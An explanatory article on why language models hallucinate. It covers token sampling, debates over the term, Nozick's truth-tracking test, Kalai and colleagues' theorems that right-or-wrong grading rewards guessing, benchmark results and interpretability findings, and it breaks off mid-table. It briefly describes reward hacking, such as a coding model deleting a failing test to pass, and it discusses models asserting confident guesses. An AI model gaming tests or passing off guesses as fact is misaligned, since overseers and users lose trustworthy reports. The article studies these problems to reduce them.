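# How AI systems confuse generated content with reality, and why it matters for safety

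## What hallucination is and what tracking the truth requires

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is plausible output that is false or unsupported and that a system presents as fact. The best-known cases involve large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong, as the dissertation dates from 2001, but each answer had the form of a correct one, with a title, a university and a year.

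Similar failures occur in systems that describe images and in agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, for example to run code. These failures matter for safety because people and other programs act on the output, often without independent access to the facts. An engineer usually reads an agent's report that the tests passed because she did not run them herself.

### How a language model produces a sentence

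A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes a single step as

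$$\hat{x}_{t+1} \sim \hat{P}_D(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far, $D$ is the training data, and $\hat{P}_D$ is the model's estimate of how text like $D$ continues. No term in the formula represents the world the text describes.

Suppose a model is completing the text "The capital of Australia is" and assigns a probability of 0.80 to "Canberra" and 0.15 to "Sydney" (the numbers are invented). Over many runs, about 80% of the completions will be true and 15% will say Sydney, which is false, even though the computation before sampling is identical every time. Always choosing the most probable token would prevent the error here, but it would produce an error every time on a question where a popular mistake is the most probable continuation.

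The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text by having it predict each next token. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, which is about 0.01 if that probability was 0.99 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. This stage produces a base model. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that the statements in the training text aren't labeled true or false, and that the model receives only examples of fluent language.

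Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards. It can reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several post-training methods make models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But post-training also introduces the risk of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse on what the measure is meant to capture. For example, a coding model that is rewarded whenever the tests pass can earn the reward by deleting a failing test.

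Lopez-Paz concludes that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Someone wins the lottery every day, although each win is improbable, and a lie becomes probable if the training text repeats it often enough. The conclusion seems right, but likelihood and truth are still related. People who write about well-documented subjects mostly write true things, so a probable continuation on those subjects is usually true, which is why these systems are useful at all. This relation depends on what people wrote, and it is weakest where they wrote little or were often wrong.

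### The word and its rivals

"Hallucination" originally described something that engineers wanted. The blog essay *Just noise in the neurons* traces the term to "Hallucinating Faces" (2000), in which Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade made high-resolution faces from low-resolution ones, although Eric Mjolsness had already used it in his 1986 doctoral thesis. The word suited the task because, as AI Weirdness' *Depixellation?* explains, many different faces shrink to the same blurred image. An upscaling program can find one face that fits, but it cannot recover detail that the blurred image lacks.

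The word then came to mean a fault. In 2017, Google researchers used it for machine translations unrelated to the source text. A year later Tom Simonite, in *Wired*, used it for image and audio systems that detect things that are not there after someone subtly alters the input. *AI hallucinations*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, replied that Google's translation system already offered spectacular examples. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in 2021, it warned of hallucinations, meaning "confident statements that are not true". That sense displaced the others after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the Cambridge Dictionary added it in 2023.

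Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination". In medicine it means a perception without an external stimulus, and *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) objects that language models have no perceptions or experiences that could go wrong in this way. Naomi Klein's complaint is political. She argues that the term names the machines' errors while feeding the industry's favourite myth about them. *Why “Hallucination”?*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, is sympathetic to her critique but argues that it assumes a mistaken story about where the term came from. The history supports the essay, since engineers were using the word long before there were commercial chatbots, but it doesn't settle how the word affects readers now.

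The leading alternative is "confabulation", the clinical term for sincere but false statements by patients with damaged memory. *Confabulation* (2024) prefers it because it does not imply sensory experience or malice and is more considerate of people with mental illness. But it also comes from psychiatry, and its users do not agree on its meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for wrong answers that persist whatever the random seed or sampling settings. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for nearly the opposite, answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Other candidates include "mirage", which is also used more narrowly for confident answers about an image that nobody supplied, and "bullshit", which implies that models are indifferent to truth. A literature review, *AI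 Hallucinations* (2024), found no formal and consistent definition of "hallucination", but it also found several rival terms with no definition at all, so changing the word would not have fixed much.

### Contradicting the text and contradicting the world

A larger source of confusion is what the output should agree with. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a user who supplies a text that dates Google's founding to 2001. The model answers 1998, which is true but contradicts the text, whereas 2001 would have agreed with the text and been false.

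Researchers call agreement with a supplied source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality. They also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations, but they define these terms in different ways. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the terms were first meant for tasks with a single explicit input, such as summarising. In that usage, intrinsic output contradicts the input, and extrinsic output can't be verified from the input, so it may well be true. Kalai and colleagues instead apply "extrinsic" to output that contradicts the training data or external reality. Their example of an intrinsic error is a miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK, where the prompt itself contains the answer. The word has one D, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) measures extrinsic hallucination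 against the training data and treats factuality as a separate matter.

*The Map of Misbelief* argues that the distinction between faithfulness and factuality fails in the Google case, because a factually correct answer would automatically count as faithful. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) instead defines a faithfulness hallucination as output inconsistent with its source, whether or not it is factually correct. Under that definition, the distinction still holds for the answer 1998.

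*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) tries to combine all of these definitions into one scheme. Under this scheme, evaluators must state the reference "world" against which they judge the output and a policy for conflicts between sources. The reference for a contract summary is the contract, including any mistakes in it, while the reference for a question about Google's history is the history itself. Much of the disagreement over definitions seems smaller once the choice of reference is explicit. In both cases, "grounding" means that the output depends on the evidence it is supposed to rest on.

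### Nozick's conditions as a test

Dependence is a stronger demand than agreement, and philosophers worked on it before there were language models. The standard account is Robert Nozick's, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), though Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, credit Fred Dretske (1971) and Alvin Goldman (1976) with earlier versions of its central idea. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint from the book, starts from a person S who believes a claim p, where p is true. That is not enough for knowledge, since S may be right by luck. He adds two conditions:

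- If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
- If p were true, S would believe that p.

Later writers call these sensitivity and adherence. When both hold, the belief "tracks the truth".

Nozick borrows a case to show what sensitivity excludes. Henry drives past a real barn and believes that it is a barn, but the region is full of papier-mâché copies. He would have believed the same thing if this one had been a copy, so he does not know. Adherence excludes a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Newspapers correctly report a dictator's death, then all the media falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth, but he would have stopped believing it if he had heard them.

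Both conditions concern only nearby possibilities, so fake barns in another country do not count against Henry. Nozick also holds fixed the method by which the person forms the belief, and *Fact-Tracking Belief and the Backward Clock* (2018) includes this refinement in its statement of the conditions. Philosophers still argue about whether the two conditions amount to an account of knowledge, and Saul Kripke and Ernest Sosa are among those cited against adherence in particular. Little of that dispute matters if the conditions are used only to test output. For that purpose, "asserts" can replace "believes", which also avoids the question of whether a language model has beliefs.

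The test of whether a system's output tracks the truth is to change the fact, or the evidence for it, while keeping the question and the system fixed, and see whether the output changes to match. Since sampling alone makes answers vary, each version needs several runs.

A model might be given laboratory records and asked whether each sample contains more than 1 mg of lead. If ninety of a hundred samples are below the limit, a model that always answers "no" is right ninety times. If we then edit one of those ninety records to read 3.2 mg, the model still answers "no". Its original answer was correct but fails the test because it didn't depend on the record.

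The two conditions rule out different errors. For the claim "this sample is over the limit," a model that always answers "yes" satisfies adherence because it never misses a contaminated sample, but it fails sensitivity because it also says "yes" for clean samples. A model that always answers "no" never raises a false alarm, but it misses every contaminated sample. An evaluation that changes the facts in only one direction will pass one of these useless models.

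*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) applies the same conditions to situations where either error can kill. In its example, a combatant in a tank takes a person for a civilian, but would have done so even if the person had been a combatant or had not been there. The paper raises the concern that adversaries will try to deceive autonomous weapons.

Editing a record can test whether a model's output is grounded in that record, but it cannot show that the record is true. A model that faithfully follows a forged log will pass. A model working from memory alone has a more basic problem. Reynolds (2026) observes in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that once training has ended, new changes in the world cannot affect such a model's output. It may name a city's mayor correctly for years and will go on naming the same person after someone else is elected. Search,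 sensors and code execution give the world a way to affect the output. Reynolds's example is a model that writes a function, runs it, reads the failed test and revises the code. A model that writes the function once and stops lacks that feedback, even if its first attempt works. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, to mean patterned support that lets one expect successes to survive checks and small changes.

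Lopez-Paz holds that the mark of an objective fact is invariance, meaning that it stays the same when the observer or the circumstances change. This suggests a companion test for models, which is to vary details that should not matter, such as the wording of the question or the opinion of the person asking, and check that the answer stays the same. Passing this test alone is weak evidence that a model tracks the truth, since it can repeat the same popular falsehood under every rewording. A model is much less likely to pass by luck if its answers must also change when the facts change.

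Calibration is different from tracking the truth, though people often confuse the two. A system is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a weather forecast, where it should rain on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. But in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by announcing 30% every morning, without using any information about that day's weather.

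Abstention means declining to answer, or answering "I don't know", when support is lacking. A factual question then has three possible outcomes: a correct answer, an error, or an abstention. OpenAI's post ranks an error as worse than an abstention. In Nozick's terms, abstaining protects sensitivity but reduces adherence, because the model asserts nothing false but also leaves true things unsaid. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that outputs "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, so an error rate means little without the abstention rate.

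## Why a model guesses a birthday it never learned

On 11 May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. They requested the day and month only if the model knew them. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

The prompt allowed the model not to answer. Kalai and colleagues use a theorem to trace the invented dates to pretraining. They argue that post-training fails to remove such guesses because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. The theorem holds under its assumptions, but the argument about grading is harder to check because it depends on how developers respond to benchmark scores.

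### Errors from error-free text

A base model would make errors even if every statement in its training text were true, because some facts follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with pet photos in the OpenAI post on their work. An algorithm trained on millions of labelled photos can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, the algorithm would keep making errors however advanced it was, since birthdays are essentially random. Spelling does follow patterns, so large models rarely misspell words.

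The theorem compares producing statements with judging them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. The training distribution $p$ assigns probability only to statements in $V$. The model's error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability that its own distribution $\hat p$ assigns to $E$.

Now suppose someone sets a test made up of the question "Is this output valid?" Half the test items are true statements drawn from $p$, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from $E$. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It accepts a statement as valid if $\hat p$ gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors in the set, and rejects it otherwise. The share of the test that this classifier gets wrong is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (the subscript stands for "is it valid"). Kalai and colleagues prove that

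$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the classifier accepts and the total that the training distribution gives them.

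The classifier can err by accepting a false statement or by rejecting a true one. Each false statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but if the classifier accepts it, the model produces it with probability above $1/|E|$, at least twice as much. Now suppose the true statements the classifier rejects make up a share $r$ of the training distribution, and so $r/2$ of the test. By the definition of $\delta$, the model must give at least $r - \delta$ of its own probability to rejected statements. True statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each rejected one has probability at most $1/|E|$. The rest must go to false statements. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

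A case with one person shows how tight the bound is. Suppose the only plausible statements are the 365 possible birthdays of someone the model knows nothing about, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. Because the classifier accepts nothing, $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore $1 - 1/364$, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

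Suppose "I don't know" counts as a valid answer, and a model always gives it even though the training text always gives a date. The classifier accepts "I don't know", which has probability 1 under the model and 0 in the training distribution, so $\delta$ is 1. This model never says anything false, so the bound can't be positive, and it does fall below zero. A model can therefore avoid the errors the bound would otherwise require by abstaining, but only if its answers differ from the training text.

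Pretraining discourages that departure. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the accepted statements by a factor $s$ and rescale so that everything still adds up to 1. If $\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)$ is the average pretraining penalty, or loss, after this change, then

$$\delta = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

When $\delta$ is not zero, a small change to $s$ in one direction would lower the loss, so the model is not at a minimum. A model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should end pretraining with a small $\delta$. Real training need not reach an exact minimum, but anyone with samples of the training text and the model's output can estimate $\delta$ by comparing the fraction of each that lies above the threshold.

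Kalai and colleagues describe $\delta$ as a measure of miscalibration, but a small $\delta$ is a much weaker property than calibration in the usual sense. It concerns a single threshold, and even a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over all statements has a $\delta$ of zero. This makes the theorem more worrying, because a model can meet the condition without being at all accurate.

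A classifier, and so a model, can make errors because it is a poor fit for the task, as well as because it lacks knowledge. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model can't tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun came at the start of the sentence, so it errs at least half the time if both are equally common. Kalai and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK in the same category, since the model receives the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, counts the letters reliably by spelling them out, but this method can't produce Kalai's birthday if the model never learned it.

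### Counting the facts that appear once

A second theorem estimates how many errors to expect on facts with no pattern. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. The training data consist of $N$ examples, each with a question and either its correct answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question that appears with its answer exactly once, and the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by $N$.

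The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the training data have missed. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings and 50 of the species appear only once, Turing's estimate is that the next sighting has a 5% chance of being a species not yet on the list. In the same way, many birthdays that appear once suggest many more that do not appear at all. Theorem 2 of Kalai and colleagues states that, with probability at least 99%,

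$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\min_c |E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question $c$, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 in the numerator is the number of valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"). The term with $N$ allows for an unrepresentative sample.

Suppose the singleton rate is 20% and $N$ is 100 million. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points, and the third is about 1.5. The floor is therefore about 18% before subtracting $\delta$. With less data the sampling correction takes over:

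| Training examples | Sampling correction | Floor before $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | below zero |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

At this singleton rate, the theorem gives no information with fewer than about 330,000 examples. This would restrict a small experiment but matters little for large language models.

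Kalai and colleagues also show that the floor is close to the best a calibrated model can do. They describe an algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen. On any other question, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, and its $\delta$ is zero.

This algorithm gets the singletons right because it memorised them. Its errors are all on questions it never saw answered, and the singletons only indicate how common those questions are. So the result does not mean that a model will fail on the people whose birthdays appear once.

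The estimate also assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and suggest that error rates may be even higher when it doesn't hold. That seems right for users who ask about their neighbours, but users who ask mostly about celebrities would see fewer errors, because models seldom get a fact wrong when the training text repeats it often.

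### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain. Santosh Vempala, who wrote the paper with Kalai and colleagues, said in a talk that nothing prevents developers from reducing the hallucination rate to zero at this stage.

The effect of post-training in practice is less clear. Kalai and colleagues' main evidence on calibration is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better outputs, made its calibration worse. Vempala says that reinforcement learning also reduced hallucination. But the charts cover only one old model and one kind of question, with no option to abstain. A model can also depart harmlessly from its training text by saying "I don't know" where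 a person would have given a date. This raises $\delta$ but need not make the model's confidence less reliable.

Post-training can also make hallucination worse. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training a model on new facts first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of guessing mainly to how developers grade models. Suppose a model's best answer has probability $q$ of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, answering has an expected score of $q$ and abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever $q$ is above zero. A model that guesses 10,000 birthdays at random will get about 27 right and rank above one that admits it doesn't know any of them.

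Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, including tests of mathematics, science and programming, and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with some hallucination.

OpenAI's 2025 results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how misleading accuracy can be. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

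The same reasoning applies more directly when developers use right-or-wrong scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, because rewards change the model itself, while a benchmark influences it only through its developers' choices. If training rewards correct guesses and doesn't penalise wrong ones, it will favour guessing even if nobody publishes a leaderboard.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

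The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and state it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$, so answering improves the expected score only above the stated confidence. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a threshold of 0.75, the 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.

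Exams have long penalised wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that a benchmark should state the penalty openly. Without a stated penalty, the right level of caution depends on the purpose, so no single model can be best for all purposes. If the penalty is stated, the same model can answer freely when it is low and hold back when it is high. They call this behavioural calibration. Evaluators can check it by varying the threshold and watching how the rates of right and wrong answers change, without asking the model to state a probability.

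They would also put such penalties into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, rather than into more specialised tests of hallucination. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature the following May and kept both parts of the proposal. Kalai and his co-authors now call a test with stated penalties an "open rubric" evaluation.

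Developers can use the same scoring rule as a training reward. Its weakness is that a model whose confidence is below $t$ on every question does best by never answering, so a harsh penalty early in training could teach it to abstain from everything. An alternative is to have the model state its confidence $c$ along with its answer and to subtract the squared error of that confidence from the reward. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

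$$y - (y - c)^2$$

For an answer with probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of $c = q$, so exaggerating or understating confidence lowers it. That maximum is $q^2$, which also gives the model a reason to choose the answer most likely to be right. This reward gives credit for a useful guess that comes with an honest warning, whereas a fixed threshold would either penalize the guess or lead the model to withhold it. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Mehul Damani and others on training models to reason about their uncertainty, but note that stated probabilities can sound unnatural in conversation, as when a chatbot says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

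### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with their theorem because the program imitates human text poorly. In the example with a floor of 18%, a model that made no errors would need a $\delta$ of at least 0.18.

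Others claim that no language model can avoid hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue this in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* with a technique called diagonalisation. They imagine listing every possible model and every possible input, and then defining the "true" answer to the first input as something other than the first model's output, the true answer to the second input as something other than the second model's output, and so on. Every model on the list would be wrong about at least one input.

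This argument is valid, but it is weak evidence about real questions because it defines the truth as a function built to contradict the models. Kalai's birthday doesn't depend on what a model says. They also claim that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but the printed proof has a slip. It matches input $k$ with model $k \bmod (k+1)$, which equals $k$, so each model again gets only one input. Matching the inputs to a list that repeats every model infinitely often would fix this.

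Their argument from the halting problem is more convincing because it concerns a question that programmers do ask. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A model that must answer this question "yes" or "no" will therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases.

The proof by Mohsin and colleagues requires the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a program stops. If the model could instead run the program for a thousand steps, answer "yes" if it stopped, and otherwise say "I don't know", it would never be wrong, though it would leave infinitely many questions unanswered. Mohsin and colleagues write that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness", which is true, but a model can be incomplete without asserting anything false.

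So the two results are compatible. No model can answer every question correctly, but a model can avoid false answers by leaving some questions unanswered. In that sense, Kalai and colleagues are right that hallucination is avoidable.

Kalai and colleagues' example, a list of stored answers and a calculator, avoids errors by doing very little, so it offers little evidence that a useful chatbot could avoid them too. They cite work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. How much a reliable model would have to leave out depends on how well it can separate facts it has learned from those it hasn't. Earlier research they cite found that models' internal activations carry some information about this distinction.

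### Would better scoring be enough?

Scoring reform would remove one reason to guess, but it wouldn't enable a model to detect when it lacks the answer. A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave a birthday even though the prompt included an instruction to answer only if it knew. Stating a penalty in the prompt might not have helped either, unless developers had also trained the model to respond to penalties.

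Developers also may not need to wait for new scoring. Kalai and colleagues concede in their post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. One OpenAI model abstained on 1% of SimpleQA questions and a later one abstained on 52%, while most major benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. This suggests that a developer who cares about errors can reduce them under the old incentives, with some loss of accuracy. The case for reform is that other developers may not accept that loss. Specialised hallucination tests have had little effect so far. Kalai and colleagues quote the 2025 AI Index report, which found that such tests "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

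More reasoning before answering doesn't reliably stop a model from guessing. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than the ordinary models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and suggested that they might be using their reasoning to recognise when they did not know. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, hardly ever declined. Search helps if it finds the answer, but otherwise right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

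The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude. Kalai and colleagues admit that their framework treats all errors as equally serious, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is false throughout, and a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong middle name. Scoring would have to differ between applications to reflect the harm that errors cause. This is one reason they settle for a stated threshold that may be somewhat arbitrary.

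### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, has the most useful recent figures. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search or other tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

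A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The answer "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The score is

$$100\cdot\frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The score ranges from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. But the prompt does not state the penalty, so a model that is 60% sure cannot determine whether it should answer.

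The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it is the share of incorrect answers among only the questions the model did not get right. At launch in November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly but had the highest score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

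Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. No real model came close to doing that, and even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. The researchers suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would reward partial knowledge more but also make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above one third.

Scores rose quickly after the launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but scored only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrong. By September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard showed GPT-6 Astra in the lead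 with 44. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and had the highest accuracy, 67%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the revised set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, so the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest on it with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The next table gives results from both versions as shares of all questions. Accuracy, net score and hallucination rate are published figures. The other shares are calculated from them, so they are approximate.

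| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Much of the progress up to September came from models knowing more rather than abstaining more. Claude Fable 5.1 got fewer questions wrong than Claude 4.1 Opus, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 73% of the time rather than admitting it didn't know, compared with about 49% for the older model. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the questions Fable 5.1 didn't get right may be harder to recognise as unknown.

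Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 9 percentage points fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1, but it gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Carbon 59. With a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. Carbon scores higher at thresholds above roughly 35%, so it is the better choice for anyone who needs a model to be at least half sure before it answers. These calculations use the existing answers, and either model might abstain more if the prompt stated a higher penalty.

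Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the revised benchmark, at 4%. It ranks no higher than third on net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. On the earlier version, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. This fits Kalai and colleagues' point that recognizing its limits can be easier for a model with little knowledge. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned some has to estimate how reliable its Māori is.

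The benchmark is also limited to questions in English, and because GPT-5 wrote them, their wording may favour related models. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that current models found difficult, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use. Training on the published questions seems less of a concern, because Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between scores on public and private questions across 86 models.

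These results show that a model with a lot of knowledge can also abstain often enough to make few false statements. The scores don't show how developers trained the models, so they can't establish what caused the improvement. Developers might have changed the rewards, added examples of abstention, or found a better way to use the model's signals of uncertainty.

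## How a model represents whether it knows a name

A model can decline to answer at the right moments only if its internal state differs between facts it has learned and facts it hasn't. Researchers look for that difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one such difference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their employer, Anthropic. The model declines to answer by default, but a familiar name suppresses that default. It can then give a false answer if it recognizes the name but hasn't learned the fact in question.

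### Declining by default

Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable substitute, in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the pregnancy disorder preeclampsia. For each prompt, the researchers trace which features strengthen or weaken others as the substitute predicts the next token. The resulting diagram describes the substitute, so they treat it as a hypothesis about Claude and test it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

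One of their prompts concerns Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". Pretraining encourages this, since a sentence that starts this way usually names a sport next. When the researchers asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

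The apology comes from a group of features that the researchers label "can't answer". Features that are active on chat prompts in general activate this group directly, so by default the model tends to decline whatever the user asks. "Unknown name" features, which any name seems to activate by default, strengthen this tendency. When the prompt names Michael Jordan, the features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

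Lindsey and colleagues found a case where this arrangement fails. When they asked Claude for a paper by Josh Batson, who worked on the study, it declined. When they asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, who is much better known, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. His name was familiar enough to suppress the tendency to decline, and the model then guessed a well-known paper from the right field.

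The researchers checked this account by strengthening or weakening features while Claude answered:

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" | Claude names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
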